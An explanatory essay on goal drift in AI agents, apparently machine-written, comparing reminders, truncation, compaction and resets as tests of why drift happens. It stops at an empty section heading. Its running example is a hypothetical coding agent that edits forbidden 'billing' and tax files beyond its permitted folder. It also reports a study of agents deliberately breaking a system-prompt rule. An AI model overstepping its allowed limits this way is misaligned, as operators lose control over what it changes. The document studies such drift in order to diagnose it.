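# Reminders, Resets and Summaries as Tests of Why AI Agents Drift from Their Goals

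## Goal drift and the common remedies

In goal drift, an AI agent's actions move further from its assigned goal over the course of a single task. An agent might follow its instructions closely for the first hour and hardly at all in the third. The standard remedies are to repeat the goal, cut or summarize the record of the work so far, or give the task to a fresh copy of the agent. Engineers use these remedies mostly to get the work finished, but the agent's response also gives evidence about why it drifted, because each remedy changes some of the possible causes and leaves others alone.

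### How an agent works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation. The continuation depends on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers that its developer sets during training. An agent is an LLM with tools, which are ordinary programs that do things like open a file or run a test. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

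*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a text, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the output to the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. One user instruction can set off hundreds of these steps.

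Context is all the text that the model reads before its next action. It usually opens with the system prompt, where the agent's operator states the goal and its limits. The rest is descriptions of the tools, the user's messages, the model's own earlier messages and tool requests, and whatever the tools returned. Some products add more text. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also loads a file of project instructions and notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The maximum length of the context, called the context window, can reach a million tokens (words or pieces of words) on many current Claude models.

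The model has no other memory of the task, and its weights stay the same throughout. By default, Claude's API keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the full history every time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. Codex works this way too. Newer options let the provider store the conversation or reuse earlier computation, which saves money and traffic, but the model still computes its next action from the same text.

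So if an agent behaves differently at step 100 than at step 1, the difference must come from the context, apart from some randomness in sampling the model's output. Changes in the outside world also affect the model only through the context. A changed file makes no difference to the model until a tool reads or runs it and returns the result.

### Drift in a coding agent

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual measure of goal drift in *Technical Report*. They give the example of a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files but gradually moves into forbidden folders. Suppose a company's program has a "reports" folder, with the code that produces monthly reports, and a "billing" folder, with the code that sends invoices. The system prompt tells the agent to change files only in "reports". A user asks it to switch the monthly reports to a new date format.

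The agent edits files in "reports" for fifty steps. At step 58 a test fails because the reports use a date function in "billing", and the agent adds one line to that function. At step 70 a colleague of the user writes that customers dislike the old dates on their invoices too, but the message does not lift the limit. By step 80 the agent has rewritten the function, and by step 100 it has also changed the invoices and is opening the file that calculates tax.

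Nothing in the loop prevents any of this. The limit is a sentence in the context, and it works only to the extent that it influences the model's output. Anthropic's documentation likewise says that the model treats Claude Code's instruction files as context, not enforced configuration. An engineer who wants to rule out an edit needs a separate program that blocks the tool.

The word "growing" in the definition distinguishes drift from a single mistake. If the agent had mistyped a path at step 58, changed one file in "billing" and then returned to "reports" for good, its operator would have had an error to fix, but the agent would not have drifted.

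Drift also differs from a loss of skill on long inputs. One such loss is what Anthropic calls "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context grows. An agent with context rot might forget the name of a function and write bad code but stay inside "reports", while a drifting agent might write excellent code in "billing". Both can occur together, since a model that fails to recall the limit may well break it, but the failed recall still has to be shown to have caused the drift.

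*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for a more closely related failure, in which the agent acts on an outdated version of a fact or rule although the current version is in its context. The paper counts a failure as state drift only after excluding other explanations, which is sensible because the label fits so many failures. In the example, the limit never changed, so the agent has no outdated version to follow. If the user had opened "billing" to the agent at step 20 and closed it again at step 40, the edit at step 58 could be state drift.

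### What each remedy changes

Suppose the user notices the problem at step 100 and wants the agent back in "reports". There are four common things to do.

A reminder restates the goal or its limits part-way through the task. Truncation deletes part of the context, usually the oldest turns, and keeps the rest word for word. Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary, which a model usually writes. A reset starts a new instance of the same model with the goal and little or none of the old context.

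The table shows what the model's context contains at step 101 in each case, assuming the truncation removes the user's request and the first fifty steps, the compaction summarizes the whole conversation, and the harness keeps the system prompt throughout.

| | Reminder | Truncation | Compaction | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit in the system prompt | Present, and repeated at the end | Present | Present | Present |
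| The user's request | Word for word | Gone | In the summary | Given again to the new agent |
| Steps 1 to 50, all in "reports" | Word for word | Gone | In the summary, much shortened | Gone |
| Steps 51 to 100, with the edits to "billing" | Word for word | Word for word | In the summary, much shortened | Gone, unless a handoff note mentions them |
| The colleague's message | Word for word | Word for word | In the summary, if at all | Gone, unless a handoff note mentions it |
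| The files in "billing" (outside the context) | Still changed | Still changed | Still changed | Still changed |

A reminder adds a sentence such as "Change files only in the reports folder" to the end of the context and leaves every earlier forbidden edit in place. The user can type it, or, on recent Claude models, an operator can insert it mid-conversation as a system message with the same authority as the system prompt. A harness can also add it automatically. For example, when a user changes the agent's permissions, Codex leaves the old permissions message unchanged and appends a new one in the same format. A reminder such as "Stop editing the billing folder" does more than repeat the goal, because it also shows the model that somebody has seen the edits and objects to them.

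OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for one of the company's programming libraries, describes an automatic truncation setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation when the input exceeds the context window. In the coding agent example, this setting would delete the fifty steps in which the agent kept to "reports" and leave the fifty in which it strayed. It would also delete the limit itself if the user had stated it in the first message instead of the system prompt. It can also be hard to know where the cut was made. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the setting was cutting inputs longer than about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' token limits.

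Other methods choose which text to remove by its type as well as its age. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results, or the model's old reasoning, without writing a summary. Clearing the tool results could remove the contents of files the coding agent had read but leave its requests to edit them.

Compaction is harder to describe exactly because someone or something has to choose what goes into the summary. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, the files that the agent examined or changed (with important code), errors and their fixes, pending tasks and the current work. It drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The system prompt stays the same, and the harness reloads the main project instructions from disk. A rule that applies only to a particular folder disappears until the agent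 next reads a matching file. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

For the coding agent, a summary along these lines might read: "Reports now use the new date format. Date function and invoices in billing updated to match. Remaining: tax file in billing." This summary is accurate, but it presents the forbidden work as the next task. The changed code may also return to the agent's context, because after a compaction Claude Code rereads up to five of the session's most recently modified files.

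Compaction works differently across products, so the term covers more than one intervention. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that summarizes only the older turns and keeps recent ones word for word, which in the example would again preserve the latest edits to "billing". One of OpenAI's methods returns all the user messages followed by a single compaction item. If the colleague's complaint about invoices came in as a user message, it would be kept in full, but the agent's own turns would not. The compaction item is opaque and not meant for human readers, so nobody can check what it retains of the edits.

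A reset goes further than the other remedies. In a 2026 article on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic distinguishes it from compaction, which shortens the history and lets the same agent carry on. A reset clears the context and starts a fresh agent with a structured note about the state of the work and the next steps. Both procedures use the same weights, and the model has no memory outside its context, so the "same" agent and the "fresh" one differ only in the text that follows the system prompt. A reset with a long handoff note is therefore similar to a compaction. If the drifting agent writes the note, it may well pass on the tax file as unfinished work.

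A fresh start can also remove less than it appears to. A new Claude Code session begins without the old conversation, but it reloads the project instructions and the notes the agent wrote for itself. A note such as "date functions live in billing, edit them there" would remain after the reset.

As Bolin observes, the main output of a coding agent is often the code it leaves on the machine. None of the four remedies changes that code. A new agent that looks into "billing" finds the folder half converted to the new date format, and a programmer would naturally finish the conversion. The user has to restore the files separately to undo the partial conversion. Claude Code makes this fairly easy on one computer by saving copies of files before it edits them, but the copies do not cover remote systems such as databases.

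### Remedies as tests

Because the weights stay fixed, a remedy can change the agent's behaviour only through the text it adds, removes or rewrites. Whether a remedy works can therefore suggest why the agent drifted. If the coding agent strayed because the limit, one sentence among a hundred steps of code and test output, had lost its influence, a reminder should help, since it puts that sentence at the end of the context. If the agent instead keeps editing "billing" because its context is full of its own edits to "billing", a reminder should help less, since it leaves those edits in place, and removing them from the context should help more.

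*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single score for how far an agent has drifted hides at least two failures, which need different repairs. Either the goal is missing from the later contexts, or the goal and the thing it concerns are both present but the model loses the connection between them. The same count of forbidden edits could come from an agent whose limit was lost when its context was truncated, or from one that still had the limit in its context but failed to connect it with the date function. Restoring the limit to the context repairs the first failure but may do little for the second.

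The cleanest way to run such a test is to replay a recorded run. The experimenter goes back to a chosen point, changes one part of the context and lets the agent continue from there. This is possible because the harness sends the whole history with each request and can alter it first, and because the interfaces accept earlier messages under the model's name that the model did not write. Claude Code can also copy a conversation into a new session and leave the original unchanged. With the coding agent, an experimenter might go back to step 57, before the first forbidden edit, and run the rest of the task twenty times with a reminder and twenty times without, since the model's output varies randomly between runs. The experimenter also has to restore the files to their state at step 57, or the replayed agent will find edits that do not appear in its context.

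Replays also have technical limits. Some Claude models check that their recorded reasoning still follows its original history. If engineers replace the earlier turns with their own summary, the reasoning in the later turns fails that check and must be removed. An experiment meant to change only the old history then also removes the model's later reasoning.

Now suppose that the user resets the coding agent and the new copy stays in "reports". The user still can't tell why the old agent drifted, because the reset removed the forbidden edits, the colleague's message and some ninety steps of unrelated text all at once, and any of these could have been responsible. The shorter context may also have made the limit easier to recall. The reset may even have had no effect, since the old agent might have finished with the tax file and gone back to the reports by itself. Ruling that out would require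 a second copy that continued without a reset.

Reminders remove nothing, so they avoid some of this, but a reminder that works doesn't show that the original limit had lost influence. A firm restatement of the limit might outweigh whatever was drawing the agent into "billing", such as the colleague's message or the example of its own earlier edits, even if the original limit had as much influence as ever.

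Failures are no easier to interpret. If the fresh agent also starts editing "billing", the cause might be a tendency in the trained weights, which every copy shares. It might equally be the handoff note, the saved notes or the half-converted folder, and the user would have to remove each of those before attributing the failure to the model.

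## What each explanation of drift predicts

At step 58 the coding agent adds a line to the "billing" folder, although its system prompt still limits it to "reports". At least seven explanations fit that edit or the ones that follow it. They predict different results when an engineer repeats the limit, edits the record of the agent's actions, starts a fresh copy or asks the agent what its goal is.

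### Seven explanations

Dilution means that the limit is still in the context but has less influence as other text accumulates. The usual argument for it is based on attention, the part of an LLM's computation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The attention weights add up to one, so the average share per token shrinks as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a limit of 50 tokens would get 1% of it in a context of 5,000 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 50,000. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) attributed chatbots' drift from their system prompts to this decay of attention, and proposed rescaling the weights to give the prompt a larger share.

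Real attention is uneven, so those percentages are only a starting point. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading inside the model. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same text, then compared its internal states (the numbers it computes at each token) along that text. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. If α is 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when t grows tenfold. Increasing the model's attention to the prompt removed or reversed the decay. A mild increase also made models follow instructions better, though they began to echo the instructions, and in multi-turn conversations the gain was only a trend. The test texts ran to about 2,000 tokens and were unrelated to the prompts.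 An agent's context is often far longer, but its messages and tool results repeatedly refer to the task, so these figures don't give a rate of drift for agents.

If the goal text is lost outright, the limit is no longer in the context. The harness always keeps the system prompt, so loss could explain the edits to "billing" only if the user had stated the limit in an ordinary message.

Under self-conditioning, an agent's own earlier actions or errors make similar ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They suggested that it arises because much of a model's training consists of predicting the likeliest next token, and after a run of mistakes that may be another mistake. Their main task was keeping a running sum, so most of their evidence concerns arithmetic errors rather than abandoned goals. On that task they found no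 such effect in models that reason before answering, which suggests that it could be weak in many current agents. Self-conditioning can explain the forbidden edits that came after step 58, but not the one at step 58, because the record contained none before it.

Pressure from later messages also explains only part of the drift here. The colleague complains about the invoices at step 70, so the complaint could explain the changed invoices but not the first edit, which came earlier.

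Ambiguity in the goal is an easily overlooked cause of drift. The operator wrote that the agent may change files only in "reports", and the user then asked for a new date format in the reports, which is set by a function in "billing". It is unclear whether the limit forbids a one-line change to that function. A careful programmer would probably stop and ask, but an agent that takes the user's request as permission has misread the limit rather than forgotten it.

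In preference change, the agent still sees the goal and interprets it correctly, but now gives it lower priority relative to something else, such as getting the tests to pass. A standing disposition is a tendency the model already has from training, which a long task reveals but does not create. For example, the model may have been willing all along to edit any folder to fix a failing test, but for 57 steps no test failed because of the "billing" folder.

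Several of these causes can work together. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 12 coding requests under a rule in the system prompt, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments appealed to security, GPT-5 mini went from no deliberate violations to breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. With the values swapped, it showed little drift. Dilution alone would not produce that asymmetry, since the contexts grew similarly in both cases. A trained leaning toward security would produce it, although the security comments may also have been more persuasive. The rise over time is harder to attribute, because every request added comments, text and often more of the agent's own violations. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their limited causal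 analysis leaves the causes uncertain.

### Predictions for four interventions

The table's predictions are for fairly clean versions of each intervention. The reminder repeats the limit in its original words. The edited history replaces the agent's forbidden edits with permitted ones of about the same length, so the context does not also get shorter. The reset gives a fresh copy of the agent the original instructions and restored files, with no notes from the old agent, and brings it to the same failing test. The recall probe asks the agent to state its goal and keeps the answer out of its later context.

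| Explanation | Reminder | Edited history, goal intact | Full reset | Recall probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Helps | Little change | Helps | Probably correct |
| Loss of the goal text | Helps | Little change unless the edit restores the goal | Helps | Wrong or incomplete |
| Self-conditioning | Helps less | Helps | Helps | Correct |
| Pressure from later messages | Helps only if it outweighs the messages | Little change while the messages remain | Helps if the messages do not return | Correct |
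| Ambiguous goal | Little change without clearer wording | May help, since past actions suggest a reading | Varies from copy to copy | Right words, perhaps the wrong reading |
| Preference change | Little change | Helps if the agent's own actions caused the change | Helps | Correct |
| Standing disposition | Little change | Little change | Little change | Correct |

The recall probe mainly detects lost text. An agent may state a limit correctly and still break it, which *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) calls "knows-but-violates". A correct answer is evidence against loss but does not rule out the other six explanations. Dilution, for example, remains possible because the question directs the model to the limit. The model may then find it easily, even if the limit has little influence while the agent is working on a failing test.

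A reminder's wording and timing matter as much as its presence. "Change files only in the reports folder, even if a test fails because of another folder" repeats the limit but also clarifies whether it applies when a test fails, so its success would fit both dilution and an ambiguous goal. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes agents that identify a requirement early and later violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, and found that bringing up stored information at chosen moments worked better than leaving it in view. Dilution would explain this result, since text can be present without having much influence. But a message that arrives just before a mistake also interrupts the agent, and the interruption may account for some of the improvement.

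### A worked model

A small formula makes it possible to check how these predictions combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each step is either on-goal or off-goal, and that

log-odds of an on-goal action = w × r − 4h − 1

Here w is the weight on the goal, which starts at 4. The goal's salience, r, is the influence of the goal text relative to its influence at the start, so r starts at 1. The off-goal share of the agent's past actions, h, ranges from 0 to 1. The final −1 is a slight leaning against the goal that every copy of the model has. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and a value of x corresponds to a 1/(1 + e^−x) chance of staying on goal. Zero means a 50% chance, and positive values mean the agent is more likely than not to stay on goal.

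At the start r is 1 and h is 0, so the log-odds are 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 and the chance of an on-goal action is 95%. Three different changes bring it down to 50%:

- Dilution lowers r to 0.25, which gives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.
- Self-conditioning raises h to 0.75, which gives 4 − 3 − 1 = 0.
- Preference change lowers w to 1, which gives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

Outright loss would take r to 0 and the chance to 27%, because only the leaning against the goal would remain.

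Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) also added up influences in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treated the log-odds of a behaviour as the sum of a prior leaning and the evidence in the context, and fitted this to an LLM that took on a persona after reading up to 128 examples. Their predictions for conditions left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the LLM's actual probabilities. This supports the additive form, but not the particular terms or numbers used here.

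In the next table, a reminder sets r back to 1, a clean history sets h back to 0, and a full reset restores all three starting values. The last row is a mixed case, in which dilution has lowered r to 0.5 and off-goal actions have raised h to 0.25.

| Cause of the fall to 50% | Reminder | Clean history | Both | Full reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution (r = 0.25) | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Self-conditioning (h = 0.75) | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
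| Preference change (w = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Dilution and self-conditioning (r = 0.5, h = 0.25) | 88% | 73% | 95% | 95% |

When drift has a single cause, the reminder and the clean history are needed to separate the explanations, because the agent's behaviour before any remedy is the same in every row. The formula multiplies w by r, so an agent with a full weight on a faded goal (w = 4, r = 0.25) acts exactly like one with a reduced weight on a vivid goal (w = 1, r = 1). Only the reminder distinguishes these two agents, and only if it changes r without changing w. If the reminder also carries a hint of disapproval that raises w, it will correct the behaviour of an agent whose preference has changed, and the engineer will wrongly diagnose dilution.

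A forceful reminder can also make dilution look like the cause of drift when it isn't. In the self-conditioning row, the goal still has its full original influence, so setting r to 1 does nothing. But a reminder in capital letters, placed right before the next action, could raise r to 1.75. The log-odds would then be 7 − 3 − 1 = 3, and the agent would be back at 95%.

### When two causes act together

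The mixed case is probably closer to what engineers see. The reminder raises the chance of an on-goal action from 50% to 88%, a clean history raises it to 73%, and only the two together restore the original 95%. An engineer who tries just the reminder will see drift nearly disappear and may well conclude that dilution was the only cause. But a third of the fall in log-odds came from the agent's own off-goal actions, so a reminder can succeed even when self-conditioning also contributes to the drift.

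Percentages are a poor way to divide the drift between its causes. The reminder recovers about 84% of the lost probability and the clean history about 51%, which adds up to 135%. In log-odds, the reminder restores 2 of the 3 lost points and the clean history restores the third. These add up exactly only because the formula is additive, and real causes might amplify each other.

The gap between 88% and 95% is also hard to detect, because chance alone could easily produce a difference that size with 20 replays of each kind. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need roughly 230 replays with the reminder alone and another 230 with the reminder and a clean history, counting one action from each replay. A small study that finds no remaining self-conditioning after a reminder is therefore only weak evidence that none remains.

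Over a longer run, the two causes also reinforce each other. In the mixed case, a quarter of the agent's past actions are off-goal but half of its new ones are, so h keeps rising. If r stays at 0.5, the formula settles with the agent on goal only about 6% of the time, compared with 73% for the same dilution without self-conditioning. If r is 1, it settles at about 94%, because off-goal actions are too rare to keep pushing h up. Even self-conditioning this strong would need something else to trigger it, much as the edit at step 58 must have had another cause.

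The remedies then differ in how their effects change over time. Suppose the engineer waits until 94% of the recorded actions are off-goal. A reminder that sets r to 1 raises the chance of an on-goal action to only 32%, but the agent slowly improves as better actions accumulate in its record. A clean history raises the chance to 73% at once, but the agent then drifts again because r is still 0.5. An experimenter who checks only the next action would rank the clean history first, but checking a few hundred steps later might reverse the ranking.

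A reset removes both dilution and self-conditioning, so it can't show which one caused the drift. The table's reset column is 95% in every row. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. One way is to replace the forbidden edits with permitted ones of the same length. Another is to keep the forbidden edits and delete only neutral text, such as long test outputs. If the agent recovers after that deletion, the amount of text was at least part of the cause.

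### Preference change and the full reset

Economists have long had to distinguish forgetting from changed preferences, because people abandon plans for both reasons. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people may drop a plan without forgetting it or learning anything new, because they weigh the near future more heavily than the distant one and the sacrifices the plan requires are now close. In Strotz's account, people can respond by closing off the tempting option in advance, or by choosing only plans they will actually keep. So reminders address forgetting and commitment devices address preferences that are inconsistent over time, but the evidence is less clear-cut. Ericson (2017), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, found that researchers who assume perfect memory get biased estimates of how strongly people favour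 the present, and that expecting reminders can make people procrastinate more. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, dispute the common view that demand for commitment devices proves preferences are inconsistent. For the coding agent, the equivalent of a commitment device is a program that blocks edits to "billing". It would stop the edits whatever their cause, so its success would not show why the agent made them.

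An engineer, unlike an economist, can start again with a copy of the agent from before the change. If the weights are fixed, this should undo a change of preference, because the change came from the agent's context. A reminder should not undo it, because the agent's priorities have shifted and it hasn't forgotten anything.

A full reset restores the context, and everything the agent's tools can reach, to the state at step 1. The weights have not changed, so the fresh copy has the same chance of each action as the original had then. In the formula, w returns to 4 because the text that had lowered it to 1 is gone. A reset therefore reverses a preference change carried by the context, while a reminder does not.

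There is good evidence that context can carry such changes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a debate, an attempt at persuasion, a reading assignment or a research task. After debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices of action. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% and 40.0%, respectively. Reading alone changed 27.2% of Grok 4's stated positions on political questions. The baseline was each model without this text in its context, which is the state a reset restores. The models had no assigned goal, so these shifts of opinion are not goal drift, but they show that an LLM's priorities can change a lot without any change to its weights.

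In longer attempts at persuasion, Geng and colleagues also found that stated positions changed early, while choices of action kept shifting as the conversation went on. An engineer who asks an agent about its priorities at two points in a task might therefore get the same answer both times even though its actions had changed.

"Preference change" therefore names an effect without identifying which text produced it. The colleague's message or the agent's own edits could have lowered the weight on the limit. The engineer can look for the source by removing one candidate at a time. The agent's record is a plausible source, since *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that agents often adopt the drift in a record that a weaker agent produced.

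Stronger reminders might help distinguish a lowered weight from a competing pressure. If the colleague's message subtracts 3 from the log-odds and leaves w at 4, the agent is again at 50%. Doubling the goal's salience would then bring this agent to 98%, but would bring an agent whose w has fallen to 1 to only 73%. Nobody has a scale for salience, so the experimenter could compare only the general shape of the response.

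### Drift that outlasts a reset

Suppose the fresh copy immediately starts editing "billing", although the original kept to "reports" at the same stage. If the weights are fixed, something from the old run must have reached the copy, such as the saved notes or the half-converted folder. If the engineer has ruled those out, somebody must have retrained the weights. This test also needs many runs, because an agent with a 95% chance of staying on goal at each action still strays about once in twenty actions, so a single bad start could be chance.

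A fresh copy may instead behave well for 57 steps and then make the same edit as the original. The drift has returned, but it didn't necessarily survive the reset. Dilution could have built up again as the new context filled, or the failing test may have triggered a standing disposition. The engineer can separate the two by giving a fresh copy the failing test right after the system prompt and the user's request, with restored files and hardly any other text. Dilution and self-conditioning have had no chance to act by then, so if many such copies edit "billing", the disposition was probably in the weights from the start. An ambiguous limit would produce the same result, so the engineer should also try a version of the limit that mentions the case explicitly.

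The formula shows why such a disposition can look like drift. Suppose the leaning against the goal is 1 in ordinary steps but 4 when a test fails because of another folder. Every copy, however short its context, then has a 95% chance of staying on goal in ordinary steps and a 50% chance at the failing test. The original agent looked reliable for 57 steps only because it had not faced that situation.

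All of this depends on the weights staying fixed, which is a fair assumption for most deployed agents. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that providers update deployed models centrally, every few weeks or months, not after each interaction. A reset a minute later will normally use the same weights, but one two months later might not, so an experimenter should record the exact model version as well as its name.

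Some newer systems change their weights while they work. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, describes a method that updates only one set of matrices in the model as it processes text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, covers other such methods, including one that rewards a model based on its own sampled answers. An agent built this way could in principle keep its off-goal habits in its weights after the engineer had cleared its entire context, so a full reset also has to restore the weights from before the task.

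## Experiments that restate the goal

A reminder is the simplest remedy to test, because it adds one message and leaves the rest of the context unchanged. Most researchers who tested reminders studied chatbots and simulated people, and a few studied agents that write code or serve customers. Reminders usually helped, though often only partly and for a short time. It is much harder to tell from these experiments why they helped.

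### Does drift level off without help?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured drift as the tested model's distance from a reference model, GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal and the same conversation. At each turn, the study compared the probabilities the two models gave to possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ. If the tested model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the reference gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37.

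Dongre and colleagues used two tasks. The first was τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which one LLM plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and another plays the company's agent. They tested the LLM playing the customer and restated its goal at turns 4 and 7. In the second task, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user pressed it to be more conversational and to add personal anecdotes. This time the reminders came at turns 3 and 6.

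The table gives averages over all turns on τ-bench. OpenAI's o1 judged how well the customer's replies fitted its profile and goal, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Judge, no reminders | Judge, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

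Reminders cut the divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's scores by roughly half to three quarters of a point. Without reminders, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range instead of climbing.

Neither measure cleanly tests whether the customer kept to its goal. Llama and GPT-4.1 would word their replies differently even if both followed the goal perfectly, so much of the divergence may not be due to drift. The judge read the full conversation, presumably with the reminders in it, and may have scored replies higher for echoing them. A third measure, semantic similarity, got slightly worse with reminders in two of the three models.

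To explain the levelling off, Dongre and colleagues proposed this recurrence:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here D(t) is the divergence at turn t, and g is a systematic increase or decrease that depends on the current divergence. The noise η never exceeds a limit ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium D* is the level at which the expected change is zero.

They estimated the equilibrium, D*, by fitting a straight line, a + b × D(t), to the change in D from each turn to the next and finding where the line crosses zero, at −a/b. The slope b was always negative, so high values tended to come before a fall, which they read as a restoring force. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. These estimates seem to come from the rewriting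 task, since the 8B model averaged only 5.8 on τ-bench.

A negative slope is poor evidence of a restoring force. When a die is rolled repeatedly, the next roll is usually lower after a six and higher after a one, although nothing pulls the die back. After a roll of D, the expected change is 3.5 − D, so a line fitted to the changes against the current roll has a slope of −1. The line explains half of the variance in the changes (an R² of 0.5), because the current roll and the next one contribute equally to it. Any series of independent noise around a constant mean behaves this way. Three of the six published slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and two of those three have an R² of 0.49.

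Unbounded drift could also pass the test. If the divergence rose by one unit every turn, with noise of standard deviation two units, the same regression over seven turns would give a slope of about −0.5 and an "equilibrium" near the level of turn 6, even though the divergence kept climbing. The real number of points behind each fit is probably seven, since eight turns give seven changes and seven points can produce every rank correlation the paper reports.

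The fit for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders has another problem. Its slope is −2.44, so the theory's equation multiplies any distance from the equilibrium by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44 at each turn. A divergence one unit above 17.6 would be 1.4 units below it on the next turn and 2.1 above it on the turn after that, so it would not settle at 17.6.

Dongre and colleagues also derive a bound on the distance from the equilibrium:

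|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t × |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

In this formula, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. According to the paper, reminders lower the equilibrium when δ̄ is larger than ε. In that case the last term is negative, and since the first term shrinks toward zero, the whole right-hand side eventually becomes negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and a starting distance of 4, the distance at turn 2 would have to be at most −1. The distance is an absolute value and can't be negative, so the bound is wrong in the case where reminders are supposed to lower the equilibrium.

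The error in the algebra looks fixable. In a linear version of the model, a constant reminder effect would lower the equilibrium by δ̄/(1 − λ), and the noise would keep the divergence within ε/(1 − λ) of the new level in the long run. Any reminder would then lower the equilibrium, even one smaller than the noise. The data show that divergence from GPT-4.1 didn't grow much over conversations of around ten turns, but they would still not show a restoring force.

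### How long a reminder lasts

Drift does not always level off in longer conversations. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, and after every four, LLM judges scored the latest part for 18 ADHD symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

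Leins and colleagues varied the content and timing of the reminders. One kind only pointed back to the persona ("Remember your persona specified in the system prompt") and asked the model to reflect it naturally. Another repeated the whole persona description. For a third kind, a separate LLM compared the judges' scores for each symptom with the scores at the start and wrote a specific correction. Reminders came either after messages 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the total score had moved by more than about four points.

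| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Pointer to the persona | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Pointer to the persona | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

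Sending reminders only when drift appeared, rather than on a fixed schedule, made no clear difference overall. In most conversations, it also produced at least as many reminders.

The pointer is the most informative of the three about what causes drift. It adds almost none of the persona's text, yet it slowed the decline by about a quarter, so the models could still use the original description when directed to it. This is evidence against the explanation that models lose the goal text outright. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better, as expected if dilution causes drift, but that message was also much longer. The pointer's effect was reliable only for the persona with strong symptoms, not for the one with moderate symptoms.

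The 87% figure is less impressive than it looks because the corrections told the model which symptoms it was showing too little, using the same 18 items that the judges then scored. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that this may have steered the models toward the test more than toward the persona. The corrections resemble telling the coding agent "You have edited two files in billing, so undo that", which would probably work whatever had caused the edits.

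Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. The average score hardly changed across the stretches of conversation with a reminder (−0.6 points for the pointer and +0.8 for the full persona), but it fell by about five points across the stretches without one. That drop includes the steep early decline before any reminder, so it exaggerates the contrast, but the benefit does seem to have ended once the reminder was gone. Dilution could explain this, and so could any other cause of drift that the reminder temporarily outweighed but didn't remove.

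Some of the decline may not have been drift, because the judges scored only the latest four messages, and a student who has already told a friend about losing a worksheet has little reason to repeat the story. A reminder of the symptoms could then raise the score by prompting the model to bring up something new.

### Length, distance and earlier replies

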